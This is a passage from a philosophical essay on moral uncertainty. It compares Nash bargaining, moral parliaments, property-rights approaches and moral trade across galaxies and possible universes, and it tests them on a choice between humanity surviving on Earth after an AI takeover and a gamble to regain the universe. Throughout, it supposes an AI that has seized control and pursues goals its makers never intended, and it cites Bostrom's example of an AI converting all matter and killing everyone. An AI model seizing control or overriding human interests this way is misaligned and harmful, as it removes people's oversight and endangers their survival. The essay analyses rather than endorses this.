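*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces voting with bargaining theory, which economists use to study how people divide the gains from cooperation. In an interview, *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Greaves compares the moral theories to voices in a person's head, bargaining about what that person should do.

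The model needs a disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargainers fail to agree. Each side measures its gains from there. Let L and B be an option's values on the linear and bounded theories, L₀ and B₀ the values of the disagreement point, and p the credence in the linear theory. The Nash solution, named after John Nash, is the option with the largest value of

(L − L₀)^p × (B − B₀)^(1 − p)

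If we multiply all the linear theory's values by a million, this product grows by the same factor for every option. The same option still wins, so k doesn't affect the choice.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions from which Nash derived the version with equal powers. Rescaling one bargainer's values must not change the solution. No other option may be better for one bargainer without being worse for another. Bargainers in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen must make no difference. The solution also tends to even out gains. For two bargainers, gains of 4 each score 16, while gains of 2 and 6 score 12.

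### One choice between survival and a gamble

Suppose extinction is the disagreement point, credence is evenly split, and the bargainers must pick one option outright. Then L₀ and B₀ are both 0, and each power is one half. Earth-only survival scores √(10^-22 × 0.8), or about 9 × 10^-12. The gamble is worth g on both theories, so it scores √(g × g) = g and wins whenever g is above about 9 × 10^-12. Someone following this rule would give up certain Earth-only survival for a one-in-100-billion chance of the full outcome.

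For other credences, the choice changes at g = r^p × b^(1 − p), where r = 10^-22 and b = 0.8 are the two theories' own shares. This threshold is a weighted geometric mean of the two shares, while averaging with k = 1 gives a weighted arithmetic mean.

| Credence in the linear theory | Nash solution, no lotteries | Average with k at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10^-12 | 0.40 |
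| 0.9 | 1.6 × 10^-20 | 0.08 |

A very small factor sharply lowers a geometric mean, and a factor of zero makes it zero. Suppose someone has a one-in-a-million credence that humanity's loss of control is as bad as its extinction. On that theory, Earth-only survival is no better than the disagreement point, so its Nash product is zero and any gamble with g above zero beats it. A theory in which the person has almost no credence can therefore veto Earth-only survival, which is the kind of fanaticism that bargaining is supposed to prevent.

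Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid the veto by letting the bargainers agree on a lottery between the options. Let q be the probability of taking the gamble. The lottery is worth about qg on the linear theory and 0.8 − q(0.8 − g) on the bounded theory. At even credence, the Nash solution makes the product of these as large as possible:

qg × [0.8 − q(0.8 − g)]

The product rises with q until q = 0.4/(0.8 − g), then falls. If this value is more than 1, the bargainers take the gamble for certain. The chosen q is just over one half for very small g, two thirds for g = 0.2, and 1 for g of 0.4 or more. With credence p in the linear theory, q is 0.8p/(0.8 − g), so if that credence is 1 per cent and g is small, the bargainers have only about a 1 per cent chance of taking the gamble the theory favours.

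The lottery removes the veto but is hard to accept as a compromise. If g is 0.01, the bargainers agree on about a 50 per cent chance of extinction, a 49 per cent chance of Earth-only survival and a 0.5 per cent chance of the full outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar objection using the example of James, who is unsure whether poverty or animal suffering matters more and is inclined to divide his charitable budget between them. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to spending, the Nash solution divides the money, but tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole budget scores equally well. They doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss.

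The reason is that maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithm of each theory's expected gain. The method therefore penalises leaving any one theory with little expected value, but not risk in the actual outcome. A 50% chance of survival gives the bounded delegates an expected value of 0.4, which counts as a fair deal for them in the calculation even though humanity may die out.

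### The disagreement point

Extinction is a convenient zero, but the bargaining doesn't have to start there. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several alternatives. Each theory might start from the available option it considers worst. The theories might start from a lottery in which each one's chance of dictating the choice equals its credence. Or the starting point might come from outside the theories, such as the result of doing nothing. In the test case, at even credence and with lotteries available, these starting points give very different results.

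| If the bargainers fail to agree | What they choose when g is between 10^-22 and 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct | The gamble with probability 0.4/(0.8 − g), and for certain from g = 0.4 |
| Each side gets the value of its worst option | A coin toss, whatever g is |
| A coin toss decides who dictates | A coin toss, whatever g is |
| Humanity survives on Earth | Survival, whatever g is |
| The gamble goes ahead | The gamble, whatever g is |

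Greaves and Cotton-Barratt proved the result in the second row for any choice between two options on which two theories disagree. The third row follows because every change in the odds of the coin makes the outcome better on one theory and worse on the other. In the last two rows, the default is already the option one theory prefers, so any other outcome would be worse on that theory. The share is 0.8 if survival on Earth is the default and 10^-22 if the gamble is. Credence makes no difference here as long as each theory has some, so a theory with 1 per cent credence gets its preferred option whenever that option is the default.

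Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no uniquely compelling starting point for the bargaining. When negotiations between two firms fail, the firms go back to what they were doing before, but moral theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Treating Earth-only survival as the natural default for people already living under AI control would give that outcome a high share because humanity is already in it. People in the full outcome could use the same argument to reach the opposite result.

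### Choices that no scale of value can reproduce

Even a clear switching point in a bargaining model does not measure how good Earth-only survival is. When extinction is the disagreement point, the gamble and certain survival have the same Nash product at g = 9 × 10^-12. A coin toss between them has a product about 150,000 times larger, because it gives each side a 50% chance of its preferred option. The Nash product is therefore not a scale of value that obeys the conditions for gambles set out earlier, since on such a scale a coin toss between two equally good prospects is exactly as good as either of them.

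Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that their method picks options but, strictly speaking, does not rank them. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that no rule for combining people's preferences into one rational ranking of lotteries can match the choices of the Nash solution or of its main rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

This limits how we can use a share from bargaining. If an average gives a share of 0.40, we can multiply it by the probability of Earth-only survival and add the result to the value of other possible futures. If the 0.40 is instead a switching point from a bargain, we know only what to choose in that situation, and the bargainers have to start again if it changes.

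### Trading votes over many choices

Tossing a coin for every decision wastes a chance to bargain when the two sides care most about different decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The utilitarian delegates care mainly about where the money goes, and the common-sense delegates about whether she kills.

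If Jenny treats the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers. If she treats them as one decision, she kills nobody and spends the money on reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both theories.

A similar trade is possible in the test case. Suppose the parliament will face many choices between Earth-only survival and a gamble, with g spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, and a coin flip decides any choice the delegates can't agree on. The linear delegates gain g from each gamble, so they care most about choices where g is high. The bounded delegates gain 0.8 − g from choosing survival, so they care most about choices where g is low. Under any efficient deal, the parliament therefore chooses survival when g is below some threshold t and the gamble when g is above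 it.

We can measure each side's result on a scale from 0 per cent, if the other side dictated every choice, to 100 per cent, if it dictated every choice itself. The linear delegates get 1 − (t/0.8)², and the bounded delegates get 1 − (1 − t/0.8)². Coin-tossing gives each side 50 per cent. The two sides' positions are symmetric, so the Nash solution must give them equal results. This happens only at t = 0.4, where each side gets 75 per cent.

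If credence is uneven and the coin's odds match it, the same calculation gives t = 0.8 × (1 − p). This is practically the share that averaging gives with k at 1, so bargaining seems to support Earth-only survival as strongly as equal ranges did, though the result depends on the agenda. Suppose g is spread evenly from 0 to only 0.01, perhaps because humanity's chance of regaining the universe would never be higher than that.

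Write s for t/0.01, the fraction of choices in which survival wins. The linear delegates now get 1 − s². The bounded delegates get about s, because with such small values of g they lose nearly the same amount, about 0.8, every time the gamble goes ahead. Measuring both from 50 per cent, the Nash product is largest when

(1/2 − s²) × (s − 1/2)

is largest, which requires 3s² − s − 1/2 = 0. The solution is s = 0.61, so the choice flips at about 0.006. The table adds two more agendas, worked out in the same way.

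| How g varies across the choices | Choice flips at | Linear delegates get | Bounded delegates get | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 0.8 | 0.40 | 75% | 75% | 1 |
| Evenly from 0 to 0.01 | 0.006 | 63% | 61% | 130 |
| Evenly from 0 to one in a million | 6 × 10^-7 | 63% | 61% | 1.3 million |
| Evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10^-22 to 0.8 | 0.017 | 98% | 94% | 46 |

The last column gives the k at which someone averaging the two theories would switch at the same point. The delegates never compare their theories' units, but they trade votes at some rate, and that rate has the same effect as k. The agenda determines the rate, much as the weights on different outcomes determine k when we normalise by variance.

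In the first three rows, Earth-only survival wins between 50 and 61 per cent of the choices. The bargain divides the agenda roughly in half, so the switching point depends mainly on where the middle of the agenda lies. It also depends on the disagreement point. If failure to agree meant extinction in every choice, the switching point in the first row would fall from 0.40 to 0.28.

Bargaining therefore favours Earth-only survival only if the agenda includes many gambles with a good chance of success, or if survival is what happens without a deal. Neither condition follows from the two theories or from the person's credences. Humanity would face a choice like this at most once, so the agenda is imaginary, and it would be hard to argue that any particular one is correct.

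### Giving each theory property

Other proposals try to find a better-justified disagreement point. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts with a banker who gives away most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours preventing climate change. Many people feel she should split her donations 60–40. Averaging almost never produces this split, because it gives all the money to whichever charity does more expected good per dollar.

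Lloyd gets the 60–40 split by treating each theory as a person who owns a share of the banker's resources equal to her credence in it. The owners can spend their shares as they like, trade with each other or sign contracts. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explored a similar system of internal bargaining, and Kaczmarek and colleagues developed the approach into Moral Marketplace Theory.

One of their cases shows why the owners need to trade. Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is seriously wrong. If each owner spends half her savings, one funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' numbers, this is worth 0 on each theory, while spending everything on bed nets against malaria is worth 3 on each, so the owners sign a contract to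 buy the nets.

The disagreement point is now what the owners would do without a contract. This works well for money, which anyone can divide, but humanity can't take 40 per cent of a gamble on extinction. For choices like this, Lloyd and Kaczmarek and colleagues give each owner a chance of dictating the choice equal to the credence in that owner's theory. When credence is split evenly, this is the coin toss used above, so the toss settles a single choice, while a series of choices leads to trade.

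Lloyd settles the terms of trade with a rule called Position Maximin instead of the Nash product, which works only for theories that treat risk in the standard way. The rule is limited to efficient deals that both sides like at least as much as no deal. It selects the one that ranks as high as possible for whichever side ranks it lower. With g spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, the eligible thresholds run from 0.23 to 0.57, and the rule gives the middle, 0.40. With g spread evenly from 0 to 0.01, they run from 0.005 to 0.0071, and the rule gives 0.006. The switching points above therefore don't depend on a special feature of Nash's formula.

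Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe a version without randomness, in which the person does whatever the lottery would most probably select. For a single choice, this brings back majority voting and its jump from 0.8 to 10^-22. They leave open which version is better. One of the three finds it plausible to let a lottery decide whether to push someone in front of a trolley to save two others, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

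The property system makes coin-tossing a less arbitrary starting point, but only for someone who already accepts that influence should be proportional to credence. A critic could reply that an account of moral uncertainty should argue for that principle, not assume it. Lloyd argues for it by analogy with markets, where people who want incompatible things start from a fair division of property and then trade. The analogy supports some fair division, but it doesn't show what one theory's fair share of a decision about extinction would be.

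### Dividing theories and changing one's mind

It is often unclear whether similar views count as one theory or several, which creates problems for some methods. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread equally over ten slightly different versions, and 10 per cent in egoism. If this person follows the single most plausible theory, egoism wins, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent. In a parliament of 100 delegates, the 90 utilitarians can vote together even though they represent different versions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula also avoids the problem, because multiplying two identical factors adds their exponents, so two copies of a theory with credence 0.25 each count the same as one with credence 0.5.

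Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash product with equal powers, and regard the choice of powers as unimportant for their purposes. With equal powers, the result can depend on how we divide theories. If extinction is the disagreement point and there are no lotteries, splitting the linear theory into two identical copies lowers the switching point from 9 × 10^-12 to 2 × 10^-15. Splitting the bounded theory instead raises it to 4 × 10^-8. Powers that match credence remove this problem for exact copies, so there is little reason to use equal powers here.

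New evidence about ethics is harder to handle, because it can undo a trade halfway through. Suppose a person with even credence lets the delegates agree on a threshold of 0.4, and the choices with low g come up first. The linear delegates give way in all of them. The person then reads more philosophy and lowers their credence in the linear theory to 0.1, which moves the threshold to 0.72. Gambles with g between 0.4 and 0.72 no longer go ahead, even though the linear delegates gave way earlier in exchange for them. These delegates end up with 19 per cent of what they could have had as dictators, instead of the 75 per cent they expected from the bargain. They would have got slightly more, 20 per cent, if they had refused to trade and a coin weighted by the person's current credences had decided every choice.

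Lloyd thinks the person should still go by their present credences, since nobody should be ruled by the "dead hand" of views they have abandoned. At each new choice, Lloyd's method reruns the history of bargaining as if the person had always had their current credences and evidence. The imaginary owners trade anyway, because they wrongly believe their contracts will be enforced. A parliament could instead negotiate a plan at the start for every way the person's credences might change, but in practice nobody could work one out.

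Lloyd's model does give people a reason to learn more about ethics. Each owner is certain that their theory is true, and so expects further inquiry to confirm it. In the first trade above, both sides would expect a perfect answer to raise their result from 75 to 100 per cent, so both would give something up to get one.

### Which decisions to bargain over

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider dependence on the agenda one of the most serious problems for bargaining. Jenny gets different advice depending on whether she treats her two decisions separately or together. Nobody can bargain over every decision of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord describe the same dilemma for parliaments. If delegates vote on each matter separately, they can end up with a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than some alternative. If they vote on everything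 together, the calculation becomes too complex to give any guidance.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they are able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should bargain over them together. This reply is sensible for Jenny but helps less with Earth-only survival. A person can decide now to accept only gambles with g above some threshold. But to bargain over that policy, the delegates have to know how often each value of g would come up, and the reply doesn't provide those frequencies. If the person decides only on the choice in front of them, the delegates have nothing to trade, and the side with more credence wins.

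Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of averaging, though they thought the best argument for bargaining was its resistance to fanaticism. In the journal version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question whether bargaining or averaging with normalised values is better. The test case fits that more cautious judgement, since both methods can produce either a high or a low share, depending on which options someone chooses to list.

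The methods differ more clearly for people who think that moral theories share a unit of value. Lloyd considers a theory T and an amplified version on which every difference in value is a hundred times larger. Moving credence from one to the other doesn't change the bargain. Someone convinced that one flourishing Earth is worth the same on the linear and bounded theories believes that the linear theory's stakes are 8 × 10^21 times larger, but that belief doesn't affect the bargain either.

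Lloyd's preferred answer is that theories have no common unit. Recall the two utilitarians who agree about humans and disagree about animals. Lloyd argues that saving a human life could matter more on the view that ignores animals, even if it seems obvious that it matters equally on both, because on that view no benefit to animals could ever justify letting a human die. Someone could similarly argue that the first flourishing Earth matters more on the bounded theory, where all the other galaxies together add only a quarter as much. Anyone convinced by this loses the main argument for a large k and may reasonably turn to bargaining. But someone who still thinks that a flourishing Earth is worth the same on both theories has no reason to let delegates bargain as if this were unknown.

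## Trades between theories over space and over possible universes

When the only choice is between certain survival and a gamble, the linear theory's delegates gain only what the bounded theory's delegates lose. Both groups can do much better if there is something to divide and they care about different parts of it. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) calls an exchange a moral trade if differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. In his example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Neither would have made the change without the other's agreement, but both think the world is better for it.

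### Dividing the reachable universe

Suppose most people hold common-sense views, on which a future of modest size can achieve nearly all possible value, and a minority are total utilitarians. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that the first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy. The Milky Way has about 5 × 10^11 of the test case's 10^22 star systems. Keeping only those systems loses less than a trillionth of attainable value on the first group's bounded theory, and giving them up loses one 20-billionth on the second group's linear theory.

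Dividing the stars among groups is useful only if the groups disagree about what to do with them. For example, total utilitarians might want to fill them with vast numbers of simple digital minds in constant bliss, an outcome others might consider worthless.

It also helps if the groups care about different places. Suppose one group values everything near Earth a hundred times as much as everything far away, and another has the opposite priorities. Each gets 50.5 points out of a possible 101 if they split both regions equally, but 100 if each takes the region it prefers. A total utilitarian who cares equally about all times has little reason to mind that distant galaxies take billions of years to reach.

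Bostrom made a similar proposal in the book *Superintelligence*. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that follows it might convert all the matter it can reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are probably not the most efficient option, so everyone would die. Bostrom would prefer to set aside the Milky Way for humanity and let the AI convert the rest, which would be nearly as good "in fractional terms".

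Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the fraction is irrelevant. The other galaxies are full of pleasure either way, so the decision affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean that 10^24 beings thrive instead of 10^45 even happier ones. Haggstrom compares the appeal to fractions to justifying a murder by pointing out that seven billion other people are still alive, but admits to sharing Bostrom's intuitive preference.

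Whether the fraction matters depends on how a person combines theories. Someone who uses bargaining or equal ranges compares the loss on each theory with the total value at stake on that theory, so a 20-billionth is negligible. But if one life is worth the same on both theories, the preserve loses about 10^45 lives on the linear theory, on Haggstrom's figures. On the bounded theory, it gains at most a little more than one flourishing Earth, or about 10^17 lives. Someone averaging the theories would then reject the preserve even with a credence of one in a trillion in the linear theory.

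In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom consider dividing resources between humans and digital minds, which could get far more welfare out of the same resources. If digital minds had 99.99 per cent of resources and humans had 0.01 per cent, a total utilitarian would consider the outcome about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be over 90 per cent as desirable as humans keeping everything, because the civilisation would be astronomically rich. They therefore want to make this compromise more likely and both extremes less likely, partly as a hedge against moral error. They think the greater challenge is to stop one side from trampling the other later.

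Division works less well when two theories are both linear but disagree about the best use of matter, because their supporters compete for the same galaxies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that two such parties with a galaxy each can at most double what they achieve. Even that requires a single way of using both galaxies that is nearly ideal by both standards.

Some bounded theories are also hard to satisfy with a small region. If goods and bads count separately, a single bad star system does so much damage that the theory's supporters would need some influence over every other galaxy too. If the ceiling on value applies to the whole universe and flourishing aliens are common, the theory's supporters would want as many galaxies as anyone else.

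### Why Earth-only survival is not such a division

Earth-only survival resembles these proposals because humanity keeps a small region and someone else gets the rest. But in the proposals, the rest goes to uses that total utilitarians value, while after a takeover the AI uses it for its own goals. The table below assumes that each theory gives practically no value to the other's preferred use of the stars. The last column shows the average with equal credence in the two theories and k = 1.

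| Outcome | Linear theory | Bounded theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear theory's preferred use everywhere | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bounded theory's preferred use everywhere | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Milky Way for the bounded use, the rest for the linear use | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One star system for the bounded use, the rest for the linear use | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Earth-only survival | practically 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

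On the bounded theory, the division and Earth-only survival are equally good. On the linear theory, the division is nearly perfect and Earth-only survival is nearly worthless. Nash bargaining favors the division just as strongly as the linear theory does. With extinction as the disagreement point and equal credence in the two theories, the Nash product is 0.89 for the division and at most 9 × 10^-12 for Earth-only survival.

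Someone can therefore be happy with a small preserve for humanity, as Bostrom is, and still think Earth-only survival loses almost everything. The preserve is attractive as a compromise because both sides get most of what they want, whereas after a takeover only the bounded side does.

### What the AI would have to do with the rest

To complete the bargain, the AI would have to use much of the remaining universe in ways the linear theory values. If it devotes a fraction f of the stars to these uses, and they are e times as good as the best possible use, then on the linear theory the outcome is worth about f × e times as much as the full outcome.

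This would hardly raise the share on the linear theory if the AI would do the same after human extinction, because the share compares survival with extinction. So suppose the AI does it only as part of a settlement with humanity and would otherwise create nothing of value. The outcome still gets 0.8 on the bounded theory. With equal credence in each theory, the shares are as follows.

| f × e | Share if k is 1 | Share if one flourishing Earth is the common unit |
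|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 2 × 10^-22 |
| One in a million | 0.40 | 10^-6 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

An AI that spared the Earth would give up less than 10^-22 of what it controlled, but one that gave half the stars to happy minds would give up half of everything it could otherwise achieve, if its own goals were also linear. The best uses of matter for two unrelated goals are unlikely to coincide, though the AI might find a use for the stars that serves both, such as running the computations it needs in happy minds.

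Forethought describes another way that owners with selfish linear goals might produce something of wider value. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves or with a good that everyone values, but each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to switch, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

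A single AI that owned everything would have nobody to make this agreement with. Forethought argues that a lone ruler might still have a reason to switch if its choice were evidence about what many similar agents in other universes would choose. This would help the linear theory only if the AI accepted that way of making decisions and the good those agents share were one the linear theory values. Neither is safe to assume about an AI with goals its makers never intended.

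Humanity would also have little to offer in return. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, people should break an agreement if nobody can enforce it and their reputation isn't at risk. An AI with complete control would be in that position. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, but humans would have to sign one before they lost power.

### Tom and Eve's bet

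The theories' delegates could also trade over universes that might have existed, which could support a much higher share without any help from the AI. The writer Wei Dai first proposed this in 2014, and *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai, 2018) summarises it. The idea starts from a change in cosmology. People used to think that the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best current estimate is a limit of around 10^120 operations.

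Imagine two people before anyone knew how many operations the universe can support. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares almost equally about all times, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support only 10^120 operations or at least 3^^^3, a number that takes a tower of 7.6 trillion threes to write with ordinary exponents. They agree that Tom will give Eve the $1 million he owns if the lower limit is correct, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if the higher one is.

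Tom could lose ten times as much money as he could win, but he still gains in expectation if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the larger universe. He thinks the ratio is vastly higher. A dollar is worth the same to Eve in either universe, so her expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000, or $450,000.

The delegates in a moral parliament could make the same bet with influence instead of money. Suppose two possible universes are equally likely, ours with 10^22 star systems and another with a billion times as many. Each theory starts with half the influence in each universe, and gets nothing of value where the other theory decides. Influence in the larger universe is worth a billion times more on the linear theory, but practically the same on the bounded theory, because either universe has far more star systems than anyone needs to approach the ceiling.

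The linear delegates would therefore give up their half of our universe for anything more than an extra half-billionth of the larger one. With no deal as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives them much more than that minimum.

| | Linear influence in our universe | Linear influence in the larger universe | Expected value on the linear theory | Expected value on the bounded theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
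| No deal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nash solution | 0% | 75% | 75% | 62.5% |

The expected-value percentages are the fraction of the maximum that each side gets. Both sides do better than they would without a deal. The bounded delegates now decide everything in our universe, so the share here is 0.8.

Even if credence in the linear theory rises to 0.9, the linear delegates still give up all of our universe, in return for the whole of the larger one. If the larger universe has a probability of only one in a million, they could still swap all their influence here for all the bounded delegates' influence there and gain about a thousand times as much as they lost. If there is no limit to how large a universe might be, no probability is too small for such a swap.

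### Bargaining behind a veil of ignorance

The theories' representatives could also negotiate before they know anything about the person they are advising. One theory might hold that each person's main task is to avoid breaking moral rules, while an aggregative theory holds that only total impact matters. Rule-breaking is equally serious whoever does it, but some people have far more impact than others. If impact follows a typical skewed distribution, the least influential 75 per cent of people might account for only 38 per cent of all impact.

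The delegates could then agree that ordinary people should follow the rules and the most influential quarter should maximise total impact. The first theory would get 75 per cent of what it values and the second 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent each if they had equal influence over everyone.

Universes differ in size even more than people differ in influence. Delegates who know every fact of logic but none of physics might agree to let aggregative theories control any infinite universe and other theories control the finite ones. If value on some theory grew faster than the size of the universe, its delegates would give up more to control the largest universes than delegates of theories on which value grows in proportion to size. Because physics would determine which theories get control, the delegates might also agree to spend a lot on physics research, much as parties to a financial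 contract pay auditors.

Forethought concedes that, on this approach, unbounded theories should have very little influence here, and cites an essay by Larks on trades between theories over space and over possible universes. The concession depends on accepting the approach, which the bargaining argument alone doesn't justify.

### Acting on a deal that nobody made

Tom would owe Eve $1 million if he had signed a contract, but he would owe her nothing if he only realised later that he would have been willing to sign one. The theories are in the second situation, because nobody arranged a deal between their moral theories before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

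Ord notes that moral uncertainty, unlike trade between people, has no default outcome. So it is also unclear whether the linear delegates ever had half the influence in each universe to trade away.

A defender of the deal can reply that people should follow the policy they would have chosen before learning which situation they were in. Decision theorists call this being updateless. A person who had promised in advance to follow the bounded theory in small universes would have done better, in expectation, by the standards of both theories. *Universes can specialize* (2026) mentions deals of this kind, which give a view more power where more turns out to be at stake by its standards, and suggests that they could still be worth keeping after people learn which universe they are in.

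Some people lose by refusing the deal. Someone who always gives each theory half the influence gets 50 per cent on both theories in the example above, when 75 and 62.5 per cent were available. A method for handling moral uncertainty should not recommend a policy that is worse on every theory the person takes seriously. Anyone who prefers proportional influence therefore has to accept either this loss or a very small role for the linear theory in our universe.

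People who average the theories with a fixed unit of value don't face this choice. If one flourishing Earth is worth the same on both theories, the linear theory already determines nearly every choice about the stars in both universes, so the bounded delegates have nothing to trade in the larger one. No other policy could be better on both theories, because it would also have a higher average and these people would already have chosen it. So the argument from possible universes gives them no reason to raise the share from 2 × 10^-22.

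Even for someone who prefers proportional influence, refusing the deal is worse only before the size of the universe is known. Once they know it is small, abandoning the deal is better on the linear theory and worse only on the bounded one. Keeping the deal means giving up influence over 10^22 star systems in return for influence in a universe that, as far as anyone knows, doesn't exist. A linear theory that values only what actually happens gives no reason to do that.

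### Changing credences and changing physics

The result of an imaginary deal also depends on when we imagine it taking place. Suppose someone was certain of total utilitarianism until last year and is now evenly split between it and a bounded theory. If the deal took place before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, there were no bounded delegates to trade with, so total utilitarianism never lost any influence. If we imagine the deal with today's credences, the bounded theory controls everything here.

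Lloyd's method, which reruns past bargaining with current credences and evidence, gives a third answer. The delegates would already know the size of the universe, so they couldn't bet on it and each side would keep its influence. This avoids honouring a deal that nobody made, but it rules out bets that would have benefited both sides.

The argument makes more sense for discoveries still to come, because a person can adopt a policy about those now. In an online discussion of *Nick Bostrom: How big is the cosmic endowment?*, estimates of the computation available to humanity range from a conservative 10^85 operations to about 10^120. Someone could decide today to give the linear theory more influence if the higher figure turns out to be right, and less if the lower one does. The theory's influence would then rise or fall with a finding in physics, even though life on Earth had not changed.

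### If the other universes are real

The linear delegates would have a better reason to keep the deal if the larger universes existed and someone there was keeping the other side of the deal. *Universes can specialize* describes how this might work without any contact between universes. A civilisation with advanced technology could simulate others, find out what they value, and produce goods for those that would do the same in return. Each universe would produce whatever it was best suited to produce. The essay suggests that universes of modest size might mostly produce goods for people whose values don't grow with scale, which would favour bounded theories in a universe like ours.

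Commenters on the essay doubted that such trade is possible. One pointed out that goods made in another universe can't be sent here, so the trade benefits only people who care about what happens in places they can never reach. Another argued that nothing we do can cause anyone in another universe to behave differently, so giving up what we value here is a pure loss. The author replied that a person's way of deciding determines both what they do and what an accurate simulation of them predicts, so cooperative people can expect cooperation from others who simulate them. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate.

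A humanity confined to Earth would be poorly placed to take part in these trades, because the AI would control almost all the resources needed to simulate other civilisations and produce what they wanted. If the trades are possible, the AI would make them and decide what to ask for in return.

### Looking for larger stakes from here

Dai acknowledges that a total utilitarian may reject the deal. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that far more might be at stake for the linear theory in our universe than the number of stars implies. Our universe might be a simulation running on a computer in a much larger universe. We might be able to get out by exploiting a flaw in the computer or by influencing whoever runs it. The people running it might also let us out, from kindness or because they want someone to talk to.

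A civilisation could use some of its resources to search for such possibilities and work out whether to act on them. Forethought lists related aims for a classical utilitarian, including trading with whoever is simulating us and maximising the probability of creating infinite value.

If any of this is possible, the linear delegates would have less reason to sell their influence here, because a universe with 10^22 star systems could be a route to a much larger one. Even a one-in-a-million chance of influencing a universe a billion times larger would be worth a thousand times as much to them as all the stars in reach. One participant in the discussion of the cosmic endowment made this reply to Dai's original argument, saying that the stakes are still high in expectation.

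This would also make Earth-only survival worse by comparison. Dai thinks that finding and using such opportunities would take a superintelligence descended from us, a lot of computation and better philosophy than people have now. Humanity on Earth could still work on the philosophy, but the AI would control most of the computation and decide how to use any opportunity it found.

These possibilities are very speculative, and some supporters of linear theories might refuse to sell for a simpler reason. They can value a second galaxy as much as the first without thinking that a universe a billion times larger is a billion times better. For instance, they might care about the fraction of a universe that contains something valuable, or give more weight to universes with simpler laws. They would then value influence in a huge universe much less, and would ask for more in return.

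The linear delegates might therefore disagree about whether to sell. Suppose credence is evenly split, three-fifths of the linear delegates sell all their influence in our universe, and the others keep theirs. The linear theory then has a weight of 0.2 here instead of 0.5. Averaging with these weights and k at 1 gives a share of 0.64, up from 0.40. With one flourishing Earth as the common unit, the same weights raise the share only from 2 × 10^-22 to 5 × 10^-22.

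## Whether dominance by one theory discredits the method

With one flourishing Earth as the common unit, even a small credence in the linear theory makes Earth-only survival worth almost nothing compared with the full outcome. Some people take this as proof that averaging is the wrong way to handle moral uncertainty. They may be objecting that a theory they think is probably false determines the result, or that the linear theory gives absurd results even for someone certain of it, since it implies that a one-in-10^21 chance of the full outcome, with extinction otherwise, is better than a secure and happy Earth.

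Philosophers call both problems fanaticism, but solving one may not solve the other. Giving every theory equal stakes stops the linear theory from dominating the average, but a person who fully believes that theory would still take the gamble. A rule against betting on tiny chances would prevent this, but a theory with 5 per cent credence could still outweigh one with 95 per cent.

### Insurance or Pascal's mugging

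Greaves and Ord agree that domination by an unlikely theory can discredit the method of maximising expected moral value. Suppose someone is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, but gives a tiny probability to a theory on which it is extremely good. If the stakes on that theory are high enough, burning cats has a higher expected moral value than leaving them alone.

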